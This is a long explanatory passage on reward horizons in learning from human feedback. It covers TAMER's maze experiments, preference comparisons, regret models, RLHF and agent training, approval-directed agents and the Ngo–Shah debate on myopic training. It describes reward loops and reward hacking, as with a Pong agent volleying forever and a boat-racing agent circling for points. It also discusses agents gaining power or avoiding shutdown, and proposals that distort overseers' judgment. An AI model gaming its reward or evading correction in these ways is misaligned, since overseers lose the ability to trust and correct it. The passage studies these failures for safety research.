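The robots did worse as γ rose. Significantly more robots reached the water all five times with γ = 0 than with γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) or γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. The experiment is good evidence against a long horizon in this kind of task, but with groups this small, it does not show that γ = 0 is better than a moderately short horizon.

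In each group, the robots that never found the water had received a higher ratio of praise to blame than any that did. Positive circuits would explain this result, which would be strange if praise simply reflected good work. The amount of praise a robot could receive and still succeed also fell as γ rose.

Trainers seemed to adapt to their robots. At γ = 0 all gave more praise than blame, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more blame. One trainer at γ = 0.9 wrote that the robot hardly responded to reward and that only the punishment key worked. But few trainers adapted enough to get rid of the loops. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models, or 83.3%, contained at least one positive circuit. (The article's preview gives 86.6%, which does not match this count.) Half of the trainers who gave mostly blame still created a positive circuit.

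All ten trainers in the γ = 0 group also created positive circuits, yet their robots were the most successful. Because these robots maximized only immediate reward, they had no incentive to follow the circuits to accumulate more.

Ho and colleagues saw similar failures when people trained learning dogs on the garden path. Each of 180 people trained one of six kinds of dog. Four kinds tried to maximize total feedback over time, and two treated feedback as a sign of which action was correct. All six kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the last two consistently learned to go into the house. The other four stayed outside collecting rewards for walking on the path.

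The reward-maximizing dogs were teachable in principle, since a simulated teacher taught all of them by giving a large reward at the house and punishing any step backwards or into the garden. Human teachers did not switch to this strategy, and they did not reduce their praise for steps along the path when a dog was exploiting that praise. The researchers repeated the experiment with another 180 people and removed the dogs' random moves, because those moves might have hidden what the dogs had learned. The same problem appeared.

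The two studies measured different things, so they don't show that these teachers were less adaptable than Kermitbot's trainers. Ho and colleagues looked at praise for correct steps, while Knox and Stone compared all praise with all punishment. A trainer can keep praising correct moves while punishing a growing number of wrong ones.

### When reaching the goal restarts the task

Using only negative rewards would remove the loops by making the agent hurry to finish, but Knox and Stone rejected this because it assumes that every ending is good. A driving agent trained this way might end the episode by crashing.

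They tried changing what happens at the goal instead. In a continuing task, the agent returns to the start when it reaches the goal, and later rewards still count towards the value of its earlier actions, so finishing no longer cuts off the praise. In the earlier example, the robot could walk the five-step path again and again, earning an average of 3 a step. At γ = 0.99 this is worth 296, compared with 50 for the circle.

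The change also keeps a uniform bias towards praise from affecting which policy is best. If a trainer adds the same amount c to every reward in a continuing task, every policy's return rises by c / (1 − γ), so their ranking stays the same. In an episodic task, a policy that takes longer to finish collects c more times. Restarting the task does not remove every bad incentive, because with a γ close to 1, a circle that gave a reward of more than 3 per step would still have a higher return than the path.

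In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with 107 trainers after exclusions, and changed only what happened at the water. This time the robots with γ = 0.99 did best, with 19 of 23 reaching the water five times within 300 moves, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. None of the differences between values of γ below 1 was statistically significant, so a long horizon now worked about as well as a short one.

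Knox and Stone described this as the first successful far-sighted learning from human reward. The horizon was long, since at γ = 0.99 and 0.8 seconds a move, a reward almost a minute away still counted for half its value. The prosthetic-arm controller had the same γ, but there a reward about a third of a second away counted for half its value.

Far-sighted robots also learned more about the task. Knox and Stone started each successfully trained robot in each of ten cells away from the best route. Robots trained with a higher γ found the water more often, and 18 of the 19 trained at γ = 0.99 found it from all ten cells. These robots might have visited more of the cells during training, which would have given them an advantage.

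The experimenters then blocked the best route two cells before the water. Of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99, 9 found another way within 100 moves. Only 1 of 14 did so at γ = 0.9 and 1 of 12 at γ = 1, and none did at γ = 0 or 0.7. The failures at γ = 0 match TAMER's inability to find detours. A far-sighted robot can learn that the area near the water is valuable and plan a new route there. Since 10 of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99 still failed, many of the robots had probably learned the route better than they had learned the goal.

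### Why the gain did not carry over to weaker planners

VI-TAMER can plan well in a maze because it can update every cell many times between moves. In a large task, an agent cannot consider every state, so most algorithms concentrate on the states the agent can reach soon, which Knox and Stone call local bias. They built aVI-TAMER to test the effects of this bias. It plans by simulating sequences of 40 moves from the robot's current position.

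With γ = 0.99 and a continuing task, the new planner did much worse. The median robot first reached the water after 250 moves, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. The new planner also made fewer updates between moves, but Knox and Stone doubted that this mattered much, because even four times as many updates would have deepened its search by less than one move.

They suspected that praise was causing a new problem. The robot's estimates all started at 0, and praise raised the estimates for cells it had already visited above those for unvisited cells. The robot then kept returning to familiar cells. The trainer could not show it that going to the water was good unless it went near the water.

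High starting estimates would encourage a robot to explore, but Knox and Stone saw problems with this solution. A robot that tried everything would often frustrate its trainer by acting against feedback and seeming unable to learn. It would also learn more slowly, losing the speed that makes human training attractive. In their later article, they suggested that starting near the average reward might help, but they did not test this idea.

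With the weaker planner, the continuing task no longer had a clear overall benefit over the episodic one, though it may have helped robots keep what they had learned. Of the robots that found the shortest route early on, about 37% later went back to a worse one in the continuing task, compared with about 78% in the episodic task. But these groups had only 11 and 9 robots, and the difference was not statistically significant.

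The result was more mixed in Mountain Car, where a continuing task made a moderate horizon safe but not a long one. Knox and Stone used the 19 frozen reward models again and sent the car back to the start whenever it reached the top. This change improved performance at every γ from 0.3 upwards, by as much as 153 steps per episode at 0.99. The best average came at γ = 0.7 and was about 8 steps per episode better than at γ = 0, although this difference could easily have been chance. Performance fell steadily above 0.7 and was very poor above 0.9.

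A last experiment added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water was. In the episodic version, falling into the pit ended the attempt, so a trainer who gave only blame would teach the robot to jump in. VI-TAMER with a continuing task again did best, but in the episodic version more robots reached the water ten times with the weaker planner than with VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone think the weaker planner was less able to find the positive circuits. A more capable agent can do more damage when its objective is wrong, a concern that also motivates later work on reward hacking.

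### What a short horizon costs

A short horizon prevents reward loops only if the trainer's feedback rates the right action highest. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, 17 of the 39 people tended to praise any step that kept the dog on the path, even one leading away from the house. A dog with γ = 0 would have no reason to seek out future praise, but it would also have little reason to prefer one direction along the path to the other. It could wander back and forth, as a far-sighted dog might do on purpose to collect more praise.

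The protection against reward loops in these experiments was also built into the program. At γ = 0, VI-TAMER only compares the predicted feedback for the available actions, so it cannot pursue a loop for the sake of later praise. A neural network trained with γ = 0 has no such rule written into it, so the maze results are only weak evidence that this training would produce myopic cognition.

The main drawback of a short-sighted agent is that the trainer has to micromanage it. If γ is below 1 but high, a trainer can in principle teach the maze by giving +1 at the water and nothing elsewhere, and the agent will work out the route. With γ = 0, the same feedback would teach the robot little more than the last of the 19 moves. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, still considered TAMER better at many complex tasks than the best far-sighted methods of the time.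 Those methods were easier on the trainer when they worked, but harder to design.

A short horizon also makes it hard for an agent to outdo its trainer. Knox and Stone were excited that a far-sighted agent could learn the trainer's goal and then find a much better way to reach it than the trainer had imagined. The same possibility is a reason for caution for anyone worried about strategies that people cannot understand.

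Knox and Stone recommended short horizons for the applications of their day, because those applications would probably suffer from local bias. For research, they recommended long horizons, preferably in continuing tasks, where they expected the greatest future advances. They supported myopic training because it worked best with the planners available, and hoped that better algorithms would make it unnecessary.

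## How comparison-based reward learning changed the horizon

Knox and Stone hoped for far-sighted agents but got them to work well only in small mazes. A few years later, long horizons had become normal in training from human feedback, largely because researchers needed to save human time. A person can practically train a robot live if it learns to follow a ball in two minutes, but an agent may need thousands of hours of play to master an Atari game.

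Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the live trainer with contractors who compared short recordings of the agent, giving feedback on less than 1% of what it did. Paul Christiano, the first author, had earlier proposed approval-directed agents, but this agent was trained to maximize reward over time, using a reward function learned from the comparisons.

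### Comparing recorded clips

The method runs three processes at once:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward. The predictions come from a reward model, a neural network that gives each step a number.
2. The software cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour. A person picks the better clip, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell".
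3. The software adjusts the reward model so that the preferred clips have higher total reward.

The third process needs a formula that links rewards to choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards added up over each clip, then:

P(person prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Suppose the totals are 3 and 5, and the person picks clip 1. The model gave that choice a probability of only 12%, so training raises the rewards in clip 1 and lowers those in clip 2. (The team also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random.)

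The reinforcement learning algorithm kept its usual long horizon, with a γ of 0.99 for Atari games and 0.995 for simulated robots. At γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away still counts for half its value, while an Atari clip lasted 25 steps. The agent could therefore pursue rewards much further ahead than the length of a clip.

The contractors had instructions not to look ahead. For the robot tasks, these read, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." The 2017 method reversed TAMER's arrangement, which relies on a far-sighted trainer and a short-sighted agent.

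On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The researchers themselves taught a simulated robot to do backflips in under an hour. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With human feedback, the agent never learned to beat the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

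One failure looked much like a positive circuit. When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and the same volley went on forever. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Excessive human praise was not the cause, because a program had supplied these comparisons.

A year later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), including three of the same researchers, discussed the choice of horizon in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They named TAMER and COACH as the two main algorithms for myopic reinforcement learning, and thought myopic agents might be less prone to some safety problems because the behavior that causes them might take several steps to pay off. But a myopic agent leaves the user to work out which actions lead to good results and to foresee long-term harm.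 They preferred to have the agent work out the actions, knowingly giving up a possible safety benefit for better performance. The user would then only have to judge outcomes, and the agent could find solutions that no person would have suggested.

### Two accounts of what a preference expresses

The formula assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call that total the partial return. They propose that people respond instead to regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. For a single step:

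regret = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

The asterisks mean that the agent acts optimally from then on. A clip's regret is the sum of the regret at each step, and people tend to prefer the clip with lower regret. Regret is an advantage with the sign reversed, measured against the optimal policy, whereas COACH's advantage is measured against the agent's current policy.

The earlier choice between left and right separates the two accounts. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and each clip shows only the first move.

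| | Going left | Going right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inside the clip (partial return) | 4 | 10 |
| Discounted value of what follows | 9 | 0 |
| Action value, Q* | 13 | 10 |
| Best possible value, V* | 13 | 13 |
| Regret | 0 | 3 |

Under the partial return account, there is a 99.8% chance that a person would prefer the clip of going right, but under the regret account, there is a 95% chance that they would prefer left.

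Knox and colleagues give a more vivid example. In one clip a car speeds towards a brick wall, and in the other a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return, because it ends before the car hits the wall, while the scrape lowers the second clip's return. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip.

To see which account fits real people, the researchers taught workers on Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination paid $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves had a small cost. The workers played the game, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After exclusions, the data contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

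Regret predicted people's choices slightly better than partial return did. The regret formula typically gave a probability of about 57% to the choice a person made, compared with about 54% for the partial return formula and 50% for a coin flip. The percentages for the two formulas are converted from the paper's measure of error.

Among pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount, people still tended to favour the clip that left the van in a better position. This is better evidence that ordinary people consider later reward when they give feedback than the dog study, which had not separated immediate from later reward. But these people knew the rewards and could see the whole map, so they may have done little more than notice that the van was closer to its destination. The regret account also assumes that people can recognize the best behaviour, which Knox and colleagues expect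 to be less true where people have less expertise.

The way researchers ask for a preference also affects what it expresses. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of steering people towards judging clips by either regret or partial return. Showing people the chosen measure for each clip and training them to calculate it both worked. Changing only the wording of the question worked in some cases. When people trained on one game and then judged another, the training in partial return carried over but the training in regret did not, perhaps because the extra learning had tired them.

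The 2017 instructions may therefore have led contractors to judge by partial return. Even so, the contractors seem to have used some foresight. In the racing game Enduro, where the aim was to pass other cars, they tended to reward any progress towards passing one. This helped the agent outperform one trained with the same algorithm on the game's true reward.

Later researchers have taken the case against partial return seriously. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids using partial return to simulate human preferences, because the resulting labels do not match people's judgments. *SP3O* (2026) proposes an account between the two, in which people consider what the agent they are watching would probably do next. They need to know how this agent behaves, but not what the best policy is. Preferences would then depend on the agent's policy, as MacGlashan's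 group found for live feedback.

### When the learned reward is really an advantage

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine what happens when people judge by regret but the software assumes they judge by partial return. The software fits numbers whose totals predict people's choices. If the choices follow regret, these numbers are optimal advantages, written A*, rather than rewards. The designer then treats them as rewards and trains an agent to maximize their total.

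This does no harm if the numbers are exact. The best action in any state has an optimal advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. The highest total an agent can get from any state is therefore 0, which it gets by always taking the best action. Because this maximum is the same wherever the agent goes, only the immediate advantage affects its choice. In the example, left has an optimal advantage of 0 and right has one of −3, so the agent goes left whatever γ is.

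Learned numbers are not perfect, and comparisons do not fix their overall level. Adding 1.5 to every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted preferences stay the same. The shift can still ruin a far-sighted agent's behaviour. Consider a task in which each step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal:

| | Correct advantage | Shifted up by 1.5 | Shifted down by 1.5 |
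|---|---|---|---|
| Step towards the goal | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Step away from the goal | −2 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Loop: one step away and one back | −2 | +1 | −5 |

After the upward shift, an agent with γ = 1 can earn a reward of 1 on every pass around the loop, so it never finishes. This positive circuit arises even without an overgenerous trainer. After the downward shift, the agent does best by ending the episode soon, even badly. If the goal is ten steps away, the agent crashes, because reaching the goal yields a return of −15, while a crash with a correct advantage of −10 yields −11.5.

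An agent that simply takes the action with the highest number avoids both problems, because a step towards the goal has the highest number in every column. Knox and colleagues call this greedy maximization:

chosen action = the action a with the highest estimated A*(s, a)

They compared it with the far-sighted approach in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. The two performed equally well in 1,005 runs, which may help explain why treating an advantage as a reward has worked so often. In 73 of the other 75, the total reward of the best loop correctly predicted which approach would do better. When that total was positive, the far-sighted agent never finished the task, which helped only if the task was best continued forever.

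Designers can reduce the problem by including steps after the end of an episode in the comparisons and giving those steps a reward of 0. In the experiments, this moved the highest number in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Christiano's team had avoided the problem by removing all episode endings that depended on the agent's behaviour.

Greedy maximization, like TAMER, takes the action with the highest predicted judgment, and Knox and Stone worked on both methods. The new version learns from comparisons instead of key presses and has a clearer justification. If preferences follow regret and the model learns them accurately, an agent with γ = 0 behaves optimally, and a longer horizon only adds opportunities for error.

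That is strong theoretical support for getting competent behaviour from myopic training, but it depends on how people form their preferences. If people judged by partial return, the greedy agent would go right and take the 10. The grid-world runs cannot show whether people judge by regret or by partial return, because a program that followed regret generated the preferences.

### How language models became single-step learners

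The horizon became short again when developers of chat models adopted comparison-based training, apparently without anyone choosing myopia for its own sake. In the usual form of RLHF, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each whole response one score. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the episode then ends, so the model doesn't learn how to earn later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this a single-step, or bandit, problem.

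In a real conversation, a clarifying question may be useless to the user by itself and still lead to a much better answer. Knox and colleagues point out that scoring each reply as a separate problem amounts to setting γ to 0, and that developers had not explained this choice. The choice makes good sense if the score is an advantage, because the rater has already taken the rest of the conversation into account, but little sense if the score is a partial return, because it then ignores later turns. The code is the same either way. The delivery game does not show whether raters actually think about later turns.

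The length of the horizon also depends on what counts as an action. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a common version of RLHF, the score arrives after the last token, and with γ = 1 the first token gets as much credit for it as the last. *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the same problem has one step if the action is a whole response, but usually many if the action is a token or a reasoning step.

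A chat model trained this way is therefore myopic about the user's next message, but its horizon extends to the end of its own answer. If it reasons for thousands of tokens before answering, all of that reasoning falls within the horizon. A strategy with several parts can earn credit if it fits inside one response.

### Agents that learn from final outcomes

An agent that writes software or operates apps works over many turns, each time acting and then reading the result. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, describe the standard way to train one. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a single reward at the end, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. A widely used algorithm called GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, then calculates:

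advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean) / the group's standard deviation

Every turn in an attempt gets the same number. If one of four attempts succeeds, each turn in it gets +1.5 and each turn in the other three gets −0.5. The optimization horizon is therefore the whole task.

*Li²SAO* (2026) describes training coding agents on attempts of up to 300 turns or one hour. The reward depended only on whether the final code passed its tests, so the first turn could get full credit for a result 299 turns later. According to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), many methods now reward whole attempts this way, including for web browsing and research.

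Shortening the horizon in this kind of training lowers performance. Ma and colleagues measured the effect on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, by training models of three sizes with γ = 0.95 and with γ = 1. The longer horizon (γ = 1) raised the share of tasks completed by about 3 percentage points for the smallest model, 10 for the middle one and 13 for the largest.

The proposed explanation is that discounting penalizes long attempts. At γ = 0.95, the first turn of a successful 20-turn attempt gets 38% of the credit for the outcome, and the first turn of a 40-turn attempt gets 14%. The models learned to use fewer turns, and their performance fell most on the medium and hard tasks, which need more of them. This is good evidence that agents need a long horizon when the reward contains no forecast, but it does not show how agents with a short horizon would do if their judge looked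 ahead.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRACE* that outcome rewards penalize every action in a failed attempt as much as the mistake that ruined it, even though many of those actions may have been useful. Researchers increasingly add feedback on individual turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes one such method, TARL, in which a language model judges each turn during training.

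Feedback on every turn resembles a trainer's key presses, but it does not by itself make training myopic. ProCredit rewards a turn according to how many more of the task's final checks pass after it than before. It then adds all later rewards without discounting (γ = 1), so each turn still gets credit for everything that follows.

### What "myopia was lost" gets right and wrong

The methods differ in what one piece of feedback judges and in how far back the credit for it reaches:

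| Method | What the feedback judges | What gets credit for it |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | A recent action | That action |
| Clip comparisons (2017) | One to two seconds of behaviour | Earlier actions too, with γ at 0.99 or 0.995 |
| RLHF for chat | One response | Every token in that response, but no earlier response |
| Outcome training for agents | The finished task | Every turn of the task |

Training lost its myopia in 2017, compared with TAMER, and again when developers moved from single responses to long tasks. After each change, an action could earn credit for setting up a much later reward, so training could reinforce loops and multi-step reward hacks.

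TAMER's short horizon was a teaching aid, not a safety measure that the field later dropped, and other live-feedback systems already had longer horizons. The horizon also did not grow steadily, because RLHF for chat shortened it. It lengthened again mainly when developers began using automatic checks of the outcome, and human preferences had little to do with that change. As far as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues know, developers do not yet widely train on people's preferences between whole multi-turn interactions.

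For the same reason, setting γ back to 0 would not turn current agent training into TAMER. In one of ProCredit's examples, an agent is asked to move a wake-up alarm and turn off two others. The agent may first have to read the list of alarms, which changes nothing and so passes no new checks. That turn gets credit for the later success at γ = 1 but none at γ = 0, whereas a trainer who understood the task could have praised it straight away.

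## Approval-directed agents and the dispute over short-horizon training

Christiano's 2014 proposal relies on a judge who can see the point of a step like reading the alarm list before anything has come of it. His essay, copied on Arbital, calls the judge Hugh and the agent Arthur. For each action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give if he considered the action at length. It then takes the action with the highest estimate:

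chosen action = the action a with the highest expected value of Hugh's considered rating of a

TAMER's rule has almost the same form, since the agent takes the action with the highest predicted human reward. The two rules differ in what the agent predicts and who judges.

| | TAMER | Approval-directed agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent predicts | The trainer's key presses | A rating given after long thought |
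| Time for each judgment | Often under a second | Hours or more, mostly hypothetical |
| Who judges | One person watching live | A person who may have assistants, computers and earlier agents |
| What the judge rates | Visible actions | Visible actions and, ideally, steps of reasoning |

Because the rating is hypothetical, Hugh can oversee many agents at once and do nothing most of the time. Christiano describes several ways to give Arthur an idea of what Hugh would say. In the one closest to TAMER, Hugh rates some actions, perhaps long after they happen, and Arthur learns to predict the other ratings. Christiano was less comfortable with this version than with the others and would not have used it where the stakes were high.

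He later made the scheme concrete enough to program. The agent usually acts without review, but occasionally it submits a description of its action to a human operator, who scores it from −1 to 1 with the help of assistants that work the same way. Training favours the action that would score highest if the operator reviewed it.

TAMER has no equivalent of the last row of the table. Arthur might do a calculation because the result will help it predict Hugh, which would be goal-directed behaviour inside a supposedly approval-directed agent. Christiano wanted Arthur to do the calculation because Hugh would approve of doing it. If Hugh rates some harmful actions highly because he does not understand them, an agent that only maximizes ratings might search for those actions, but Hugh would not approve of the search. A reader of the essay objected that this does not remove the problem of Hugh's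 errors, since he could misjudge a step of reasoning as easily as an action.

### The lesser of two abilities

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the quality of its decisions depends on whichever is less able. In chess, Arthur plays moves that Hugh would think are good, even though it ought to play moves that actually are.

Christiano replies that Hugh, the overseer, can judge decisions much smaller than a chess move, such as which lines of play Arthur, the agent, should examine next. If Arthur makes billions of such choices a second, and each is as good as Hugh could make it with long thought, the whole system can play far better than Hugh. This works only if Hugh can recognize good small choices and those choices together produce good play. Hugh can also start with a simple agent and use it to help him oversee a better one.

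In a follow-up essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano specifies more exactly that the overseer must know everything the agent knows to guide its choice, but does not need to know more. In his example, one of two boxes contains a diamond, and the overseer does not have to find out which one. If the agent's evidence favors box A, an overseer with the same evidence will rate A higher, and the agent will do as well as its evidence allows.

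Requiring users to know everything the agent knows is still demanding, and Christiano listed whether AI assistants could make this possible as an open problem. In another essay on Arbital, he says users would have to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems, though they could take days over a decision that the system makes in seconds. He also admits that such agents have only as much foresight as their users, and thinks this is partly why the agents tolerate errors.

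### What happens when the overseer gets it wrong

Christiano expected approval-directed agents to fail gracefully. If Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur, the agent, becomes a careless worker. A machine with a slightly wrong goal might aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values, but Arthur does not. Arthur also has no reason to hide the problem unless Hugh would approve of hiding it, so somebody would probably notice and correct the mistake.

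He also argued that an agent needs only a vague understanding of people to predict that they would not approve of being killed. Many slightly wrong models of human approval would lead to behaviour like asking the user what to do, and the user could then correct the model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, was less optimistic. As Christiano reports the objection, a system that predicts human approval might infer that people approve of whatever maximizes some quantity, get the quantity slightly wrong, and then predict approval for a disastrous action. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction, and that the system should easily detect that it was at least uncertain.

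Ryan Carey, another commenter, made what seems the stronger objection. Most actions that resemble things people do may well be safe, but an approval-directed agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating rather than a typical one, and a search over many actions tends to find those whose ratings are predicted too high. The old experiments are little reassurance, because a Tetris agent chooses among a few dozen placements, whereas an agent that can write any program or email has vastly more options among which to find an overrated one.

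Christiano acknowledged on Arbital that if people rate an agent's proposals, training may favour proposals that distort the judgment of anyone who reads them. He added that some safety researchers thought this ruled the approach out.

### How to rate a risky bridge

An overseer who always prefers the right action can still cause trouble by choosing ratings badly. In Christiano's example, an agent, Arthur, is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh, the overseer, knows whether it will hold. Suppose Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else. The table compares these ratings with illustrative ones that reflect how good each outcome is.

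| | Crossing | Taking a detour |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing rating if the bridge holds (99%) | 1 | 0 |
| All-or-nothing rating if it collapses (1%) | 0 | 1 |
| **Expected all-or-nothing rating** | **0.99** | **0.01** |
| Outcome rating if the bridge holds (99%) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Outcome rating if it collapses (1%) | −100 | 0.9 |
| **Expected outcome rating** | **−0.01** | **0.9** |

With all-or-nothing ratings, Arthur drives across, because crossing is most likely to be the best action. With the outcome ratings, it takes the detour, as it would for any collapse rating below −9. Christiano also suggested that Hugh could rate each action by what Arthur knew at the time, marking down any crossing that Arthur did not know to be safe. He thought Hugh should probably do both.

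Both sets of ratings put the actions in the right order, whether or not the bridge holds. The right order is therefore enough only when the agent can predict the ratings exactly. If the overseer knows something the agent does not, the size of the ratings matters too. TAMER could have the same problem whenever a trainer reacts to something the program's features leave out, because its model would average over the cases. Trainers with one key for praise and one for blame also cannot easily show how much worse a collapse is than a detour.

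### Christiano's three worries

Christiano ended the 2014 essay with three main concerns. Two of them were whether an approval-directed agent could be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer, and whether programmers could define approval through examples alone or would first need to share a vocabulary with the machine. He was cautiously optimistic about both.

The third concern, which he thought probably the most important, was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it. He guessed that this would depend on how AI developed. If developers searched blindly for agents, testing many candidates and keeping those that earned the most approval, they would have little control over how the agents worked internally. An agent that maximized approval in the tests might not do so elsewhere, just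 as evolution selected people for reproducing without making them care only about having children.

Modern training resembles this kind of search because it adjusts a neural network until its outputs score well. Christiano later decided that he had been too pessimistic and that such methods could probably produce approval-directed agents. But his original concern still matters for neural networks, which lack TAMER's built-in rule for choosing actions.

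### Ngo's case against myopic training

In 2020 Richard Ngo, a researcher at DeepMind, published an essay arguing that myopic training had unclear safety benefits and major drawbacks. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, replied at length in the comments. Their exchange is the most detailed examination of the reasoning behind approval-based training, although neither ran an experiment.

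Ngo first argued that rewarding individual actions demands more of the supervisor than rewarding outcomes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the supervisor only has to recognize a good outcome, and the agent works out which actions led to it. A simple program can check whether AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, has won. Ngo thought AlphaGo would have arrived years or decades later if people had needed to understand the merits of each move before rewarding it.

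Sending an email raises the same difficulty on a small scale. Under myopic training, the supervisor must decide immediately whether the email was a good idea. With a longer horizon, the supervisor can give the email a reward of 0, wait for the reply, and reward the agent then. Training will assign some of the credit for that later reward to the email.

Shah agreed that this was a significant handicap if people could specify rewards correctly, but he did not think they could. Someone has to predict effects that take decades to appear, and he would rather trust the overseer's idea of a good result than the agent's. Ngo accepted that plans lasting years would need some prediction under either kind of training.

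Ngo's second argument was mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the approval for taking action a in state s. For any such approval, there is a reward that makes the same behaviour optimal for a far-sighted agent:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest M available in s′)

In the example of choosing between left and right, a far-sighted overseer with γ = 0.9 gives left an approval of 13 and right an approval of 10. Going left leads to a step with an approval of 10, so its reward is 13 − 0.9 × 10 = 4. Going right leads to nothing further, so its reward is 10. Both match the example's original rewards. An agent with γ = 0 that learns from the approvals will go left, and so will an agent with γ = 0.9 that learns from the converted rewards. Ngo concluded that a short horizon does not in itself prevent dangerous long-term behaviour.

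The algebra is right and consistent with the failure of long horizons in Mountain Car, where Knox and Stone used the same numbers at every γ without converting them.

Shah accepted the equivalence and asked why anyone would use it. An overseer who gives approval has already worked out which actions lead to good results, and converting the approval into reward makes the agent work them out again. Ngo agreed that a plain conversion gained nothing. He saw a benefit only if the overseer later noticed an earlier mistake in judgment and added a reward to correct it.

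Another commenter, TurnTrout, thought the equivalence proved too much. A similar construction can describe an agent that acts at random as maximizing some reward, but that description does not make the agent likely to seek power. Whether approval is dangerous therefore depends on how the overseer decides what to approve.

### Are errors in approval less dangerous?

Shah's main argument for myopic training was that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophe the best way to score, while a small error in approval probably won't. Simple rewards tend to favour gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any long-term goal. Approval favours them only if the overseer thinks they are right.

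Shah's claim depends on people's actual errors being less harmful when they judge actions than when they assign rewards, because the worst case is the same for both. Suppose γ is 0.99 and every reward is wrong by at most 0.5. An agent that maximizes those rewards can fall short of the best possible return by at most 100. If instead every approval rating is within 0.5 of the true action value, an agent that always takes the top-rated action can also fall short by at most 100.

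Ngo tested the claim with the hypothetical example of a robot that collects berries. A reward for each berry gives the robot a reason to gain power, since a more powerful robot can collect more berries. If a supervisor instead approves of actions that seem likely to lead to more berries, and predicts correctly, actions that gain power will earn approval too. Ngo expected that approval would have to rely on such predictions to train a competent agent.

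Shah replied that a supervisor who saw the robot trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove, and that the robot would then stop. Ngo answered that a supervisor who can notice this can also give the robot a negative reward.

TurnTrout thought approval still had an advantage, because many separate judgments would have to go wrong in ways that combined into a dangerous plan. Ngo did not think the judgments were separate. If the supervisor uses the same forecast to rate every action, one mistake in the forecast can affect every rating.

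Shah's remaining claim was that people judge actions better than they assign rewards. He cited a well-known failure in which an agent playing a boat-racing game went round in circles to collect points. A person judging the agent's actions would not have approved of the circling. Shah conceded that a person giving rewards by hand might also have prevented it, in which case his point was that approval comes more naturally to people. He supported this with the COACH paper by MacGlashan's group, which found that people's feedback on an action depends on how the agent has been behaving.

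The older experiments support Shah on tasks of this kind. The garden-path study is better evidence than COACH because its dogs reliably learned to go into the house only if they treated feedback as an evaluation of their actions. Praising every correct step does little harm if the learner doesn't add up the praise across steps.

Ngo answered that the COACH tasks had known targets, and the trainer only had to push the robot towards them. For an agent meant to find new strategies, nobody knows the value of each action in advance, and it is much easier to say which outcomes are good. The same point applies to the Tetris, maze and dog experiments. Their trainers sometimes had to look ahead, but none had to judge a strategy they did not understand.

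The two also disagreed about how people judge actions in ordinary life, and both came to see this as their main disagreement. Ngo thought people naturally think about outcomes. An overseer would then decide whether to approve an action by imagining its result and judging how good it was, and might as well wait to see the real result. Shah thought people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb. He said that most people reject killing one person to save five with the organs, and that they usually don't reach this judgment by comparing outcomes. If approval can draw on rules like this, it contains information that a forecast of results would miss.

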